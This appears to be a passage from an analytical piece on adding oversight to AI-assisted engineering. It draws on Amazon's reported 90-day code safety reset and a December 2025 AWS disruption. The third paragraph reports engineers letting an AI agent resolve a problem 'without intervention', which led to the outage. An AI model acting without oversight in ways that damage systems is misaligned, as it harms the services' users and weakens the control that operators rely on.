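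Business Insider reported on a temporary "code safety reset" at Amazon, based on internal documents. According to NDTV, it lasts 90 days and covers 335 critical systems, and engineers have to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* adds that the measures were meant to create "controlled friction" while the company strengthened its longer-term safeguards. Amazon's denial and this report could both be true if the two-review rule applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

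The reset closely follows the middle of the retrofit procedure. Amazon identified the systems where a mistake would do the most damage, slowed changes to them and added review for a fixed period. The time limit is sensible, but 90 days without an outage wouldn't prove the reviews worked, because the company acted after an unusually bad week and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. The second review also adds little if the second reviewer assumes the first has checked properly.

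An earlier incident at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, led to a similar dispute. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention", The Stack reports. According to GeekWire, Amazon blamed the December 2025 disruption on a user's mistake in setting up access controls and said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. The company added safeguards but denied that the AI was at fault. For someone planning a retrofit, the agent's access matters more than who was to blame, because narrower permissions would limit the damage on either account. Unlike human reviewers, permissions also aren't affected by fatigue.

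The outdated wiki needs a different remedy, and Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. The insurer's assistant similarly depends on policy documents, so the head of claims should assign someone to remove the old ones so that the assistant doesn't apply last year's terms to this year's claims.
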